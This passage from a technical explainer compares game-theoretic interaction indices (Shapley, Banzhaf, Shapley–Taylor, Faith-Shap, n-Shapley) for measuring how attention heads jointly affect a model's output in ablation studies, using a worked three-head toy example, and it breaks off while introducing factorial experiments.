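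Their replacement axiom uses partnerships, which are groups whose members contribute nothing to any coalition until all of them are present. A partnership therefore behaves like one player, and the axiom requires its interaction index to equal the value the partnership would have as one merged player. This is easier to defend, since the joint effect of a partnership in any context is just what the whole group adds. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, given linearity, symmetry and a dummy axiom that covers partnerships, their axiom is equivalent to the recursive one, so it leads to the same index.

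The partnership axiom still depends on a choice about how to count a merged group. Suppose three heads are all necessary for a score of 1. The Shapley interaction index treats any two of them as one merged player that shares the credit equally with the third head, so the pair gets 1/2. The chaining index instead counts the pair as two heads out of three and gives it 2/3. *The Chaining Interaction Index among Players in Cooperative Games*, by Marichal and Roubens, introduced this index and built it from the chains along which a coalition grows one player at a time. The index gives S a share |S|/|T| of each dividend m(T), which in the toy model comes to −2/3 for AB and 1/3 each for AC and BC. Like the Shapley interaction index, it equals the Shapley value for single players and satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, so the Shapley value alone does not determine how to score a pair.

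There are also alternatives to comparing "always present" with "always absent". Casajus and Tido Takeng (2021), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Owen value*, measure how one player's payoff changes when another leaves the game. With Shapley values, removing B from the toy model raises A's payoff from 1/6 to 1/2, a change of 1/3. The recursive axiom gives a larger change, from 0 to 1/2, because it starts with B in place before A in every order. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, instead divide A's Shapley value according to the influence of the other players, splitting the 1/6 into −1/6 due to B and 1/3 due to C.

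For ablation experiments, the recursive axiom corresponds to a clear question: how much more is head A worth, on average, when head B is always on than when it is always off? The index is a good choice for answering that question, but it is not the only reasonable measure of interaction.

### Leakage and the missing total

The index gives each group a share of the dividend of every larger set that contains it, so one dividend counts toward several scores. The toy model's three-way dividend of −1 contributes −1/3 to each single head, −1/2 to each pair and −1 to the triple, for a total of −3.5. A pair's score therefore combines the interaction of the two heads alone with parts of every larger interaction that includes them.

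For the same reason, the terms do not sum to the total effect. The single heads in the toy model sum to 1, which is v(all) − v(∅). The pairs add 1/2 and the triple subtracts 1, so all the terms sum to 1/2. The mismatch can be much greater in larger games. If a score of 1 requires all k components, each pair of them has an index of 1/(k − 1), and the k(k − 1)/2 pairs sum to k/2. For 26 heads, the size of the IOI circuit, the pairs alone would sum to 13.

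This is harmless in the index's original setting. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that game theorists want to divide v(all) among the players, which the single-player terms already do. Paying two players again as a pair would make no sense, so the interaction terms only add information about which players work well together. The double counting becomes a problem when someone explaining a model wants to divide its output into separate and joint effects. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that it can exaggerate interactions and give them signs that seem wrong, and they designed a different index whose terms sum to the total.

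The full set of Shapley interaction indices nevertheless contains all the information in the table of scores. Grabisch and colleagues recover the dividends with

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} B_{|T|-|S|}\, I(T)$$

where the B's are the Bernoulli numbers, a standard sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0. For A and B this gives −1/2 + (−1/2)(−1) = 0, their original dividend. The calculation needs the triple's index as well as the pair's. From I(AB) = −1/2 alone, one cannot tell whether A and B have a dividend of −1/2 of their own or half of a three-way dividend of −1.

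## The Banzhaf interaction index and other weightings of contexts

The Shapley interaction index gives every context size the same weight. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every single context the same weight, which makes it the plain average of a group's joint effect. Fujimoto and colleagues credit it to Marc Roubens, who in 1996 extended to groups a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf had published in a law review in 1965. For a group S of s components among n,

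$$I_B(S) = \frac{1}{2^{n-s}} \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{2^{|T|-|S|}}$$

This is the expected joint effect of S when each component outside S independently stays intact with probability 1/2. For T containing S, the dividend m(T) contributes only if all members of T outside S stay intact, so the second form weights it by the probability that they do.

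In the toy model, A and B each get 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and C gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4. These values sum to 5/4, although the intact model scores 1. The sum is too high because the three members of the triple each receive a quarter of its dividend of −1, which leaves a quarter of it unassigned. Each pair's dividend is fully divided between its two members, so the total is 1 + 1 − 3/4 = 5/4.

The pair scores are the same as the Shapley ones, because each pair has only two contexts and both indices weight them equally. The indices can differ once there is a fourth head. With ten components, a pair has 256 contexts, and the weights are already far apart:

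| Other components intact, out of 8 | Contexts of each size | Banzhaf weight of each size | Shapley weight of each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 1 | 0.4% | 11.1% |
| 1 or 7 | 8 | 3.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 or 6 | 28 | 10.9% | 11.1% |
| 3 or 5 | 56 | 21.9% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 27.3% | 11.1% |

For a pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, about 96% of the Banzhaf weight is on contexts with 59 to 83 of the other 142 heads intact. Contexts with at least 90% of the 142 intact have about a tenth of the Shapley weight but less than 10^−23 of the Banzhaf weight.

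This matters most for large interacting groups. If a score of 1 requires all 26 heads, each pair has a Shapley interaction index of 1/25 and a Banzhaf interaction index of 1/2^24, or about one in 17 million. The same is true of large sets of substitutes, except that the indices are negative. If any one of 26 heads is enough for a score of 1, two heads interact only when the other 24 are off, so their Shapley and Banzhaf indices are −1/25 and −1/2^24.

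Banzhaf values satisfy 2-efficiency, which means that if two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. However, the values of all players do not sum to the total effect. In the toy model, A and B each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging them gives a player with a value of 1/2, whereas their Shapley values sum to only 1/3. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* explains that keeping the recursive axiom but replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

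### The best low-order approximation

The Banzhaf index also comes out of a prediction problem. Hammer and Holzman, in *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992), looked for the linear function of the on-off variables that has the smallest total squared error over all 2^n coalitions. For the toy model it is

$$v \approx -\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac14 b + \tfrac34 c$$

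and the heads' coefficients are their Banzhaf values. Hammer and Holzman prove that the best linear function has the same average score as the original and the same average gain from switching on each component. They compare it with a tangent plane, which matches a curved surface in height and slope at one point, while their approximation matches on average over all coalitions. In the toy model it accounts for 73% of the variance in the eight scores. Its worst error is for C alone, where it predicts 1/2 and the true score is 0.

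Allowing pair terms gives a better fit:

$$v \approx -\tfrac18 + \tfrac14 a + \tfrac14 b + \tfrac14 c - \tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 ac + \tfrac12 bc$$

Every prediction is now off by exactly 1/8, and the pair coefficients are the Banzhaf interaction indices. C's coefficient has dropped from 3/4 to 1/4 because the pair terms now account for part of its effect. In each fit, only the highest-order coefficients are guaranteed to equal Banzhaf indices. *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2007) reports that Hammer and Holzman solved the linear and pairwise cases, and that Grabisch and colleagues later found the formula for every order.

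The Faith-Banzhaf index, from *Faith-Shap*, uses all the coefficients of a single fit. The experimenter first chooses a maximum order, and C's score is 3/4 if that maximum is one and 1/4 if it is two. The index is more suitable for someone who wants a short formula that predicts the model's scores than for someone who wants a fixed measure of one head's importance.

Hammer and Holzman also consider linear functions that must match the scores of the empty and full coalitions exactly. This constraint shifts every coefficient by the same amount. In the toy model, each drops by 1/12, to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which are the Shapley values. The coefficients equal the Shapley values in every three-player game. In larger games, the fit must also weight coalitions unequally to produce the Shapley values.

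### The Walsh–Fourier identity

Fourier analysis has a version for on-off variables, often named after Joseph Walsh. It writes the table of scores as a sum of parity patterns, one for each set R of components:

$$v(S) = \sum_{R \subseteq N} F(R)\,(-1)^{|R \cap S|}$$

The pattern for R is +1 when an even number of its members are intact and −1 when an odd number are. *SPEX* derives a simple link between the coefficients F and the Banzhaf interaction index:

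$$I_B(S) = (-2)^{|S|}\,F(S)$$

The pair case shows why. F(ij) averages the signed scores of all 2^n coalitions, where the sign is plus if both or neither of i and j are intact and minus if exactly one is. These are the signs in the second difference, so the signed scores add up to the second differences summed over all 2^(n−2) contexts. The index divides this sum by 2^(n−2) and F(ij) divides it by 2^n, so F(ij) is a quarter of the index. For A and B, the signed scores of AC, BC and ABC are −1, −1 and +1, so F(AB) is −1/8 and the index is −1/2.

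The parity patterns are orthogonal over the full set of coalitions, so the best value of one coefficient does not depend on which others are in the fit. That property underlies both variance decompositions and algorithms that search for a few large coefficients.

Noise also has less effect because every coalition's score contributes to every coefficient. Suppose an experimenter scores all 1,024 coalitions of ten components, and each score has an independent error of standard deviation σ. The standard error of a pair's score is then 2σ for the dividend, 0.34σ for the Shapley interaction index and 0.125σ for the Banzhaf interaction index. Under these assumptions, the Banzhaf index has the smallest error of any weighted average over contexts, because equal weights minimize the variance.

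### Other inclusion probabilities

The coin need not be fair. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, let each component outside the group stay intact with probability p, which gives

$$I_p(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T)\,p^{|T|-|S|}$$

In the toy model, the score of A and B is −p and the score of A and C is 1 − p. A and B therefore appear more redundant when C is intact more often, and A and C appear less synergistic when B is intact more often.

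Changing p can reverse the sign of an interaction score. Marichal and Mathonet give the example of majority voting among three players, where any two can win. Two players need each other when the third is absent, but either is enough when the third is present, so each pair's score is 1 − 2p. The score is 0.8 at p = 0.1 and −0.8 at p = 0.9. At p = 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf interaction index, it is 0 even though every pair interacts in every context.

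The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices correspond to different assumptions about an unknown p. The Shapley index results when all components share one unknown probability and every value is equally likely, as in the derivation from Owen's extension. The Banzhaf index results when each component has its own independent unknown probability. Known probabilities that differ between components would allow the extra weight on early-layer heads that symmetry rules out.

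All these rules are *probabilistic interaction indices*, meaning that each averages the group's joint effect over contexts, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the *cardinal-probabilistic* ones, a context's weight depends only on its size, the group's size and the number of components. Fujimoto and colleagues derive this narrower class from axioms. Additivity and symmetry work much as before. A monotonicity axiom excludes negative weights, and the dummy axiom for partnerships makes the weights sum to 1.

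Every cardinal-probabilistic index is also an average of I_p over some distribution of p, and that distribution may differ between group sizes. The main choices of distribution for pairs are as follows.

| Index | Distribution of p | Share of a dividend with two further members | Score of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | always 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Index from Lovász extensions | concentrated around 1/2 | 2/7 | −1/2 |
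| Shapley | uniform from 0 to 1 | 1/3 | −1/2 |
| Chaining | density 2p, average 2/3 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| External | always 1 | 1 | −1 |

The third index comes from Marichal and Mathonet's 2007 paper, which applies the same least-squares method to decision problems in which a criterion can be partly satisfied. The chaining index, from Marichal and Roubens, gives more weight to larger contexts. The external index, as Fujimoto and colleagues call it, measures the joint effect with every other component intact.

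### Which contexts should an ablation study use?

Uniform sampling requires no choice of p, and one set of random coalitions provides estimates for all 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. A shared sample is much less efficient if p is far from 1/2. At p = 0.9, only 1% of coalitions have both members of a given pair off, which is required to compute the second difference. A theorem in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) implies that the effect of measurement noise on a pair's score is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). For the same number of runs, the resulting standard error is 2.8 times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 1/2, and 25 times as large at p = 0.99. Running all four on/off combinations of a pair in each sampled context avoids this increase, but then every pair needs its own runs.

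*SPEX* provides some evidence from masking a model's inputs. On questions with 8 to 15 sentences of supporting text, a pairwise Faith-Banzhaf fit explained 63% of the variance in a Llama model's outputs under random masks. A pairwise Faith-Shap fit, which puts more weight on very small and very large coalitions, did far worse than predicting the average output. On short film reviews, with a different model, Faith-Banzhaf explained 96% of the variance and Faith-Shap 93%. The comparison favours Faith-Banzhaf because the test masks were uniformly random, and Faith-Banzhaf minimises error on such masks. The results are little evidence of which fit would better predict the effects of small changes to an intact input.

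The main objection to uniform sampling is that it mostly tests the network far from normal operation. With about half of GPT-2 small's heads off, later layers may receive inputs unlike any from training, and the model may no longer do the task at all. If the score then stays near its floor whether or not a given pair of heads is on, the pair's second differences will be near 0, even if the two heads depend on each other completely in normal operation. If a behaviour strictly requires 26 heads, including the pair, the other 24 are all intact in 8% of contexts at p = 0.9 and 79% at p = 0.99, compared with one in 17 million at p = 1/2. This is a good reason to sample contexts with few heads off when studying how heads work together in the normal model.

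Contexts too close to the intact model can miss dependencies that appear only when more components are removed. Suppose any one of three heads can supply a piece of information. With the third head intact, removing either or both of the other two has no effect, so the external index for the pair is 0. If the third head is kept with probability p, the pair's score is −(1 − p), which is only −0.1 at p = 0.9 but −0.5 at p = 1/2. The backup heads in the IOI circuit create a similar problem for tests of a pair of its primary name movers.

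A smaller set of players reduces the conflict. Ma and colleagues took the 16 most active SAE features for each prompt, removed random subsets of them with p = 1/2, and left everything else in the activation unchanged, so about eight features were missing at a time instead of half the network. Adding pair terms to a model of single-feature effects improved its ranking of unseen feature subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task. The improvement held in all nine cases they retested at p = 0.75, so it does not depend on removing exactly half the features. But when they subtracted only half of each removed feature's contribution, single-feature effects explained more of the variation in eight of the nine cases, so some of the interaction measured under full removal comes from the size of the intervention.

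Restricting the players can also hide redundancy among them, because a backup outside the chosen set stays on in every context. If there is enough compute, measuring a pair at several values of p is more informative than measuring it at one. A score that moves from 0 towards −1 as p rises suggests that the two components are substitutes that need other components in order to matter, like A and B. If it moves from −1 towards 0 instead, that suggests other components can replace both members of the pair.

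## Indices whose terms add up to the total effect

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices describe how a pair behaves on average, but their terms do not sum to the total effect, v(all) − v(∅). Terms need to have that sum, a property called efficiency, to show how much of a model's score comes from single heads and how much from pairs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) write in *Distributing Synergy Functions* that efficiency gives each number a meaning, since a score of 0.2 then accounts for 0.2 of the change in output.

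Dividends already add up to the total effect, but n components have 2^n − 1 of them. Limiting the terms to a maximum order k makes the list much shorter, with 10,440 terms for GPT-2 small's 144 heads at k = 2. However, leaving out the higher dividends changes the sum. Without the triple's −1, the toy model's terms add up to 2 instead of 1. An efficient index of order k therefore has to distribute every dividend above order k among groups of at most k components.

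### Why the Shapley axioms leave a choice

For k = 1, the axioms of linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency allow only the Shapley value. For k = 2 they allow many indices. Take the unanimity game for t components, which pays 1 when all t are intact. The dummy axiom gives 0 to any group with an outside member. Symmetry gives every single member the same score w₁ and every pair of members the same score w₂. Efficiency then requires

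$$t\,w_1 + \frac{t(t-1)}{2}\,w_2 = 1$$

Without the pairs, the only solution is w₁ = 1/t, but including them leaves one equation with two unknowns, so the solution is no longer unique. For three components, one solution gives each single component a weight of 0 and each pair a weight of 1/3, and another gives each single component −1/6 and each pair 1/2.

The four axioms do not guarantee that a pair is assigned its full dividend. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe an index called Recursive Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to the Shapley values. At order 2 it assigns half of a pair's dividend to the pair and a quarter to each member, yet it satisfies all four axioms. They exclude such cases with a further axiom, the baseline test for interactions, which requires a dividend of order k or lower to go entirely to its own group.

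Shapley–Taylor, Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values all pass this test, so they differ only in how they divide the dividends above order k. They also give each component the same total once the joint terms are shared out. Baniecki and colleagues prove that splitting each pair's score equally between its members, and adding the members' own scores, gives back the Shapley values. This happens because, in the unanimity game, symmetry gives all t members the same total and efficiency makes that total 1/t. Head C therefore gets 2/3 under all these indices, which differ only in how much of that 2/3 is joint.

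### Shapley–Taylor

The Shapley–Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues leaves every dividend below order k where it is. It splits each higher dividend equally among the groups of exactly k components inside that set:

$$I_{ST}(S) = \begin{cases} m(S) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \displaystyle\sum_{T \supseteq S} \binom{|T|}{k}^{-1} m(T) & \text{if } |S| = k \end{cases}$$

At order 2, a third of the triple's dividend of −1 is added to each of the toy model's three pairs. Pair AB scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, and pairs AC and BC each score 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The single heads' scores equal their dividends of 0, and the terms sum to 1.

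The order-k scores are also averages over contexts. Put all the components in a random order and measure the joint effect of S with only those components intact that come before every member of S. Unlike in the Shapley interaction index, the members of S are not fused into one player, and the earliest of them tends to come near the start, so small contexts get more weight. For a pair among n components, the contexts of size t have a total weight of

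$$\frac{2(n-1-t)}{n(n-1)}$$

For two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the second-order Shapley-Taylor interaction index gives a weight of 1/72 to the context where all other heads are off and 1/10,296 to the context where they are all on. The Shapley interaction index gives both contexts a weight of 1/143.

The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function away from a point using its derivatives at that point. Let g(x) be the expected score when each component is independently intact with probability x, so that the total effect is g(1) − g(0). Expanding around x = 0 and stopping at order 2 gives

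$$g(1) - g(0) = g'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-x)\,g''(x)\,dx$$

The slope at 0 is the sum of the single components' dividends, and the remainder is the sum of the pair scores. For the toy model, g(x) = 2x² − x³. The slope at 0 is 0 and the remainder is 1, so the pairs account for everything. The cross-derivative of A and B is −x, and g″ counts each pair twice, so their part of the remainder is

$$\int_0^1 2(1-x)(-x)\,dx = -\tfrac13$$

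The *interaction distribution* axiom makes the index unique. In a unanimity game for T, it requires every group smaller than both T and k to score 0. If T has fewer than k members, T must score the full 1 by efficiency. If T has k or more members, only its subsets of size k can have nonzero scores, and symmetry makes those scores equal. Linearity extends the result to every game.

### Faith-Shap

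*Faith-Shap* starts from the weighted regression whose coefficients are the Shapley values, with its exact fits at the empty and full coalitions, and allows a term E(T) for every group of up to k components. The index consists of the terms that minimise

$$\sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subsetneq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} E(T)\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S) \propto \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

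The weights μ are the Shapley kernel, which emphasises very small and very large coalitions. Fitting the empty and full coalitions exactly makes the index efficient, because the prediction for the full coalition is the sum of all terms. The paper also proves that a regression-based index is efficient only if it fits both coalitions exactly. Among these regression-based indices, Faith-Shap is the only one that satisfies the four axioms.

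In terms of dividends, the solution for a group S of at most k components is

$$E(S) = m(S) + (-1)^{k-|S|}\,\frac{|S|}{k+|S|}\binom{k}{|S|} \sum_{T \supsetneq S,\ |T|>k} \frac{\binom{|T|-1}{k}}{\binom{|T|+k-1}{k+|S|}}\; m(T)$$

For k = 2 and a triple T, the multiplier of m(T) is 1/2 for each pair and −1/6 for each single. The triple's dividend of −1 in the toy model therefore lowers each pair's score by 1/2 and raises each single's by 1/6, which gives

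$$v \approx \tfrac16 a + \tfrac16 b + \tfrac16 c - \tfrac12 ab + \tfrac12 ac + \tfrac12 bc$$

This formula is exact for the empty and full coalitions and off by 1/6 for the other six. A formula built from the Shapley–Taylor terms is exact for single heads but off by 1/3 for every pair, so its total squared error is twice as large.

### n-Shapley values and additive models

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, repair the Shapley interaction index I instead of replacing it. Their n is the maximum order, here called k, and other papers call the result k-SII. Groups of size k keep their Shapley interaction index, and smaller groups receive a correction:

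$$\Phi_k(S) = \begin{cases} I(S) & \text{if } |S| = k \\[4pt] \Phi_{k-1}(S) + B_{k-|S|} \displaystyle\sum_{T \supset S,\ |T| = k} I(T) & \text{if } |S| < k \end{cases}$$

The B's are again the Bernoulli numbers. At order 2, where only B₁ = −1/2 appears, each component's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the indices of the pairs it belongs to. Head C's score is 2/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/6. Heads A and B also score 1/6, which is their Shapley value, because their pair indices of −1/2 and 1/2 cancel.

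The Bernoulli numbers follow from efficiency. Suppose the terms up to order k − 1 already have the right sum. Raising the order to k adds I(T) once for each group T of size k, and adds it again, multiplied by a coefficient, for each smaller group inside T. These additions must cancel:

$$1 + \sum_{s=1}^{k-1} \binom{k}{s} B_{k-s} = 0$$

For k = 2 this is 1 + 2B₁ = 0, so B₁ = −1/2. For k = 3 it is 1 + 3B₂ + 3B₁ = 0, so B₂ = 1/6. Once k reaches the number of components, the corrections remove all the double counting and the scores equal the dividends.

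A generalized additive model (GAM) is a statistical model whose output is a sum of curves, one for each input. Some versions add terms for pairs or larger groups of inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg show that each way of scoring a model with some inputs absent corresponds to exactly one decomposition of this kind, with the dividends as its terms. If that decomposition has no terms above order k, then n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all recover it exactly. For a GAM without interactions, plain Shapley values are enough to recover it. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a GAM on US census data about commuting times, and the estimated Shapley values for one input lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that input.

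Recovery also depends on how the experimenter fills in absent inputs. Take the additive function x₁ + x₂, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. If the method replaces an absent input with its expected value given the other, the decomposition contains an interaction of −ρ(x₁ + x₂) that the function does not have, because each input alone carries information about both. Filling in absent inputs independently of the present ones removes this interaction.

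Raising k changes the n-Shapley scores only if the game has higher-order interactions, so comparing successive orders can show whether k is high enough. Sampling noise limits this check. In tests with ten inputs, Bordt and von Luxburg could estimate a pure three-way interaction precisely, but doing the same for a pure seven-way interaction would have required impractically many samples. Smaller samples produced spurious lower-order effects.

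### Telling the indices apart

At order 2, the toy model separates Shapley–Taylor from the other two indices but does not separate those two from each other:

| Group | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C alone | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, B | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| A, C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B, C | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sum of all six terms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With three components, a pair has only two contexts, and Faith-Shap and n-Shapley both weight them equally. With four components, the two indices weight contexts differently. Suppose a game has value 1 when all four components are intact and 0 otherwise. The second difference of a pair is 1 when the other two components are both intact and 0 otherwise, so each pair's score is the weight the index gives to that one context.

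| | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with neither of the others on | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Weight with one of the others on | 1/3 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Weight with both on = score of each pair | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/3 |
| Score of each single | 0 | −1/5 | −1/4 |
| Six pairs + four singles | 1 + 0 | 9/5 − 4/5 | 2 − 1 |
| Predicted score with three on (true score 0) | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/4 |

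Faith-Shap has the smallest squared error under the Shapley kernel by construction. The n-Shapley terms have an error 6% larger, and the Shapley–Taylor terms have one almost twice as large.

The gap between the indices grows with the size of the interacting group. If a score of 1 requires all 26 heads of a circuit, the order-2 scores are:

| | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap | n-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
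| Each pair | 1/325 | 1/117 | 1/25 |
| Each single | 0 | −8/117 | −6/13 |
| All pairs + all singles | 1 + 0 | 2.8 − 1.8 | 13 − 12 |

All three sets of terms are efficient, but the n-Shapley scores are hard to read as shares of the total. Each head gets almost −1/2, although no head ever lowers the score. These negative numbers only offset the 13 that the pairs contribute. With any 12 heads intact, the n-Shapley terms predict a score of −2.9 and the Faith-Shap terms −0.26, while the true score is 0. But in both of these unanimity games, the n-Shapley terms have the smallest total squared error over the coalitions with exactly one component on or exactly one off, among order-2 formulas that are efficient and treat all components alike.

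### The dispute over axioms

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize the Shapley interaction index using, among other examples, the game a + b + c + q·abc, where each component adds 1 and all three together add a bonus q. Shapley–Taylor gives each component 1 and each pair q/3. Correcting the Shapley interaction index for efficiency gives each pair q/2 and each component 1 − q/6, which is negative for q above 6 even though every component always helps. (The paper prints 1 − q/3, but the terms would then not sum to 3 + q.) Faith-Shap gives the same scores as n-Shapley in this game, so the objection applies to it too.

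The best reply is that the single scores are parts of a formula and make sense only together with the pair scores. For q = 12, any two components together score 2, but the Faith-Shap terms predict 4 and the Shapley–Taylor terms predict 6. A single component scores 1, which Shapley–Taylor predicts correctly, while Faith-Shap predicts −1. Faith-Shap therefore fits better overall but is less accurate for single components, the cases that are easiest to interpret.

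The indices disagree similarly on majority voting among three players. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley give each player 1/3 and each pair 0, while Shapley–Taylor gives each player 0 and each pair 1/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues find the zeros for pairs unreasonable because no player can win alone. But each pair's second difference changes sign when the third player joins, and Shapley–Taylor's score for the pair is positive only because it gives the difference without the third player twice the weight of the difference with that player. Pairs that interact can also score zero in other games, such as three-way XOR.

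*Faith-Shap* raises the opposite complaint, that Shapley–Taylor depends too much on what happens in tiny coalitions. In its example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. With two or more others present, the second difference of any pair is −0.1. The order-2 scores are:

| | Each person | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
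| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 |
| n-Shapley | 0.5 | 0 |

The Shapley–Taylor scores for pairs indicate synergy even though nearly every context has friction. A person working alone produces nothing, so the second difference is 1.9 when nobody else is present, and this context gets 18% of the weight. If friction rises to 0.2 per pair, the total effect and every Shapley–Taylor score are 0. The example favours Faith-Shap because, apart from a special rule for people working alone, it contains only single and pair effects. Still, ablation experiments can have the same feature. A head may do nothing when every other studied head is off, in which case the Shapley–Taylor score for that head is 0 at every k above 1.

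A defender of Shapley–Taylor can answer that 0 correctly measures what a person achieves alone. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the index "top-distributing" because it moves all higher-order effects into the largest groups it covers, and say this can be an advantage or a disadvantage depending on the goal.

Researchers also disagree about whether scores should depend on k. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) objects that Faith-Shap requires a new regression for each k, with no simple relation between the solutions. *Faith-Shap* treats this dependence as desirable, because the way an efficient index distributes higher-order effects has to depend on which groups are available to receive them. The n-Shapley scores also depend on k. Head C's score, for example, is 2/3 at order 1, 1/6 at order 2 and 0 at order 3. The underlying Shapley interaction indices stay the same, however,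 which is a practical advantage because an experimenter can compute them once and combine them for any k.

Fumagalli and colleagues also prove that the pairwise Shapley interaction indices solve a weighted least-squares problem, which counters the claim that only Faith-Shap gives an optimal approximation. They conjecture, with support from experiments, that the same holds at higher orders. Their approximation adds the Shapley values of the intact components and subtracts half the index of every pair with exactly one intact member. When only C is intact in the toy model, this gives 2/3 − ½(1/2 + 1/2) = 1/6. The subtraction removes C's share of effects that need A or B.

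*Faith-Shap* calls the recursive and interaction distribution axioms less natural than the original Shapley axioms. That is reasonable, but its own uniqueness result also adds a requirement, that the index come from a regression. Each index is unique under its own extra condition, so the uniqueness theorems give no reason to prefer one index over another.

The intended use is a better guide to choosing an index. Shapley–Taylor measures what each group smaller than k adds with everything else off, and assigns the rest of the total to groups of size k. Faith-Shap gives the formula of order k that best predicts coalition scores under the Shapley kernel. The n-Shapley values measure how strongly groups of size k interact on average when every context size counts equally, with lower-order terms chosen so that all the terms sum to the total effect. For pairs of attention heads, only the Shapley–Taylor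 scores for single heads are direct measurements, but they describe a model with all the other studied heads ablated.

### Computing the scores

*Faith-Shap* also claims a computational advantage, since a regression uses every sampled coalition to estimate every term. On film reviews of 15 words, Faith-Shap's pair scores reached a set accuracy after about 890 model evaluations, compared with 2,780 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. On a bank marketing dataset, the figures were about 890, 7,370 and 10,420. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the index from that of the estimation method, because the paper estimated the other two indices from random orderings. Fumagalli and colleagues later built a regression method for the Shapley interaction index and found it more accurate than existing samplers, so the advantage of regression is no longer unique to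 Faith-Shap.

Newer methods fit a surrogate and read the scores from it. Heidari and colleagues use a tensor network, which stores a huge table of coefficients as a product of small ones. They evaluate it with the other components at several common inclusion levels and recover a polynomial for each group's joint effect. Their method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ at comparable accuracy. The same idea could serve all three indices. If D(x) is a pair's expected second difference when every other component is intact with probability x, its order-2 score is

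$$\int_0^1 w(x)\,D(x)\,dx$$

where w(x) is 2(1 − x) for Shapley–Taylor, 6x(1 − x) for Faith-Shap and 1 for n-Shapley. Once D is known, changing the index requires no further model runs.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) adapts the method to inputs that form a graph, such as molecules, by giving the tensor network the same connections as the graph. With as few as 50 model evaluations, its Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. It also computes Shapley interaction indices, from which the n-Shapley values follow directly. In both methods, the calculation is exact only for the surrogate. The graph version also assumes that interactions are mostly local, so dense long-range dependencies may require a larger tensor network or different connections.

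Baniecki and colleagues connect Shapley–Taylor to directional scores. In their division of the Shapley values, B contributes −1/6 to A's value and A contributes −1/6 to B's, which add up to the Shapley–Taylor score of −1/3. These two parts are always equal when the method starts from Shapley values, but they can differ when it starts from a gradient-based attribution method, and they then show which component depends more on the other.

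## Functional ANOVA and factorial experiments on components

Statisticians were measuring joint effects in crop trials before game theorists defined dividends and interaction indices. In a factorial experiment, the experimenter fixes a few levels for each of several factors and tests every combination of levels. An ablation study that scores all 2^k coalitions of k components is a factorial experiment with two levels per factor, intact and ablated.

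Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, explains that results from testing one factor at a time may not hold when other factors change. Suppose one researcher compares fertilizers on a single crop variety, and another compares varieties at a single level of fertilizer. If either recommends a change, the other's results may no longer apply. Single ablations have the same weakness, since they test each head against one fixed setting of all the others. Yates credits the modern method of varying several factors together mainly to Ronald Fisher, who in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926) called the rule of asking nature one question at a time "wholly mistaken".

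Fisher argued for factorial experiments on grounds of efficiency. Suppose an experimenter has eight runs to study three heads, and each score has an independent error of variance σ². Running the empty model twice and each head alone twice gives each head's estimated effect a variance of σ². Running all eight coalitions once gives each head's estimated average effect a variance of σ²/2, because every run contributes to every comparison. The experimenter can also estimate the interactions from the same eight runs.

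### Main effects and interactions

One of Yates's examples is a trial of nitrogen and potash on peas. These are the total yields over six replicates:

| | No potash | Potash |
|---|---|---|
| No nitrogen | 317.3 | 307.5 |
| Nitrogen | 365.1 | 327.1 |

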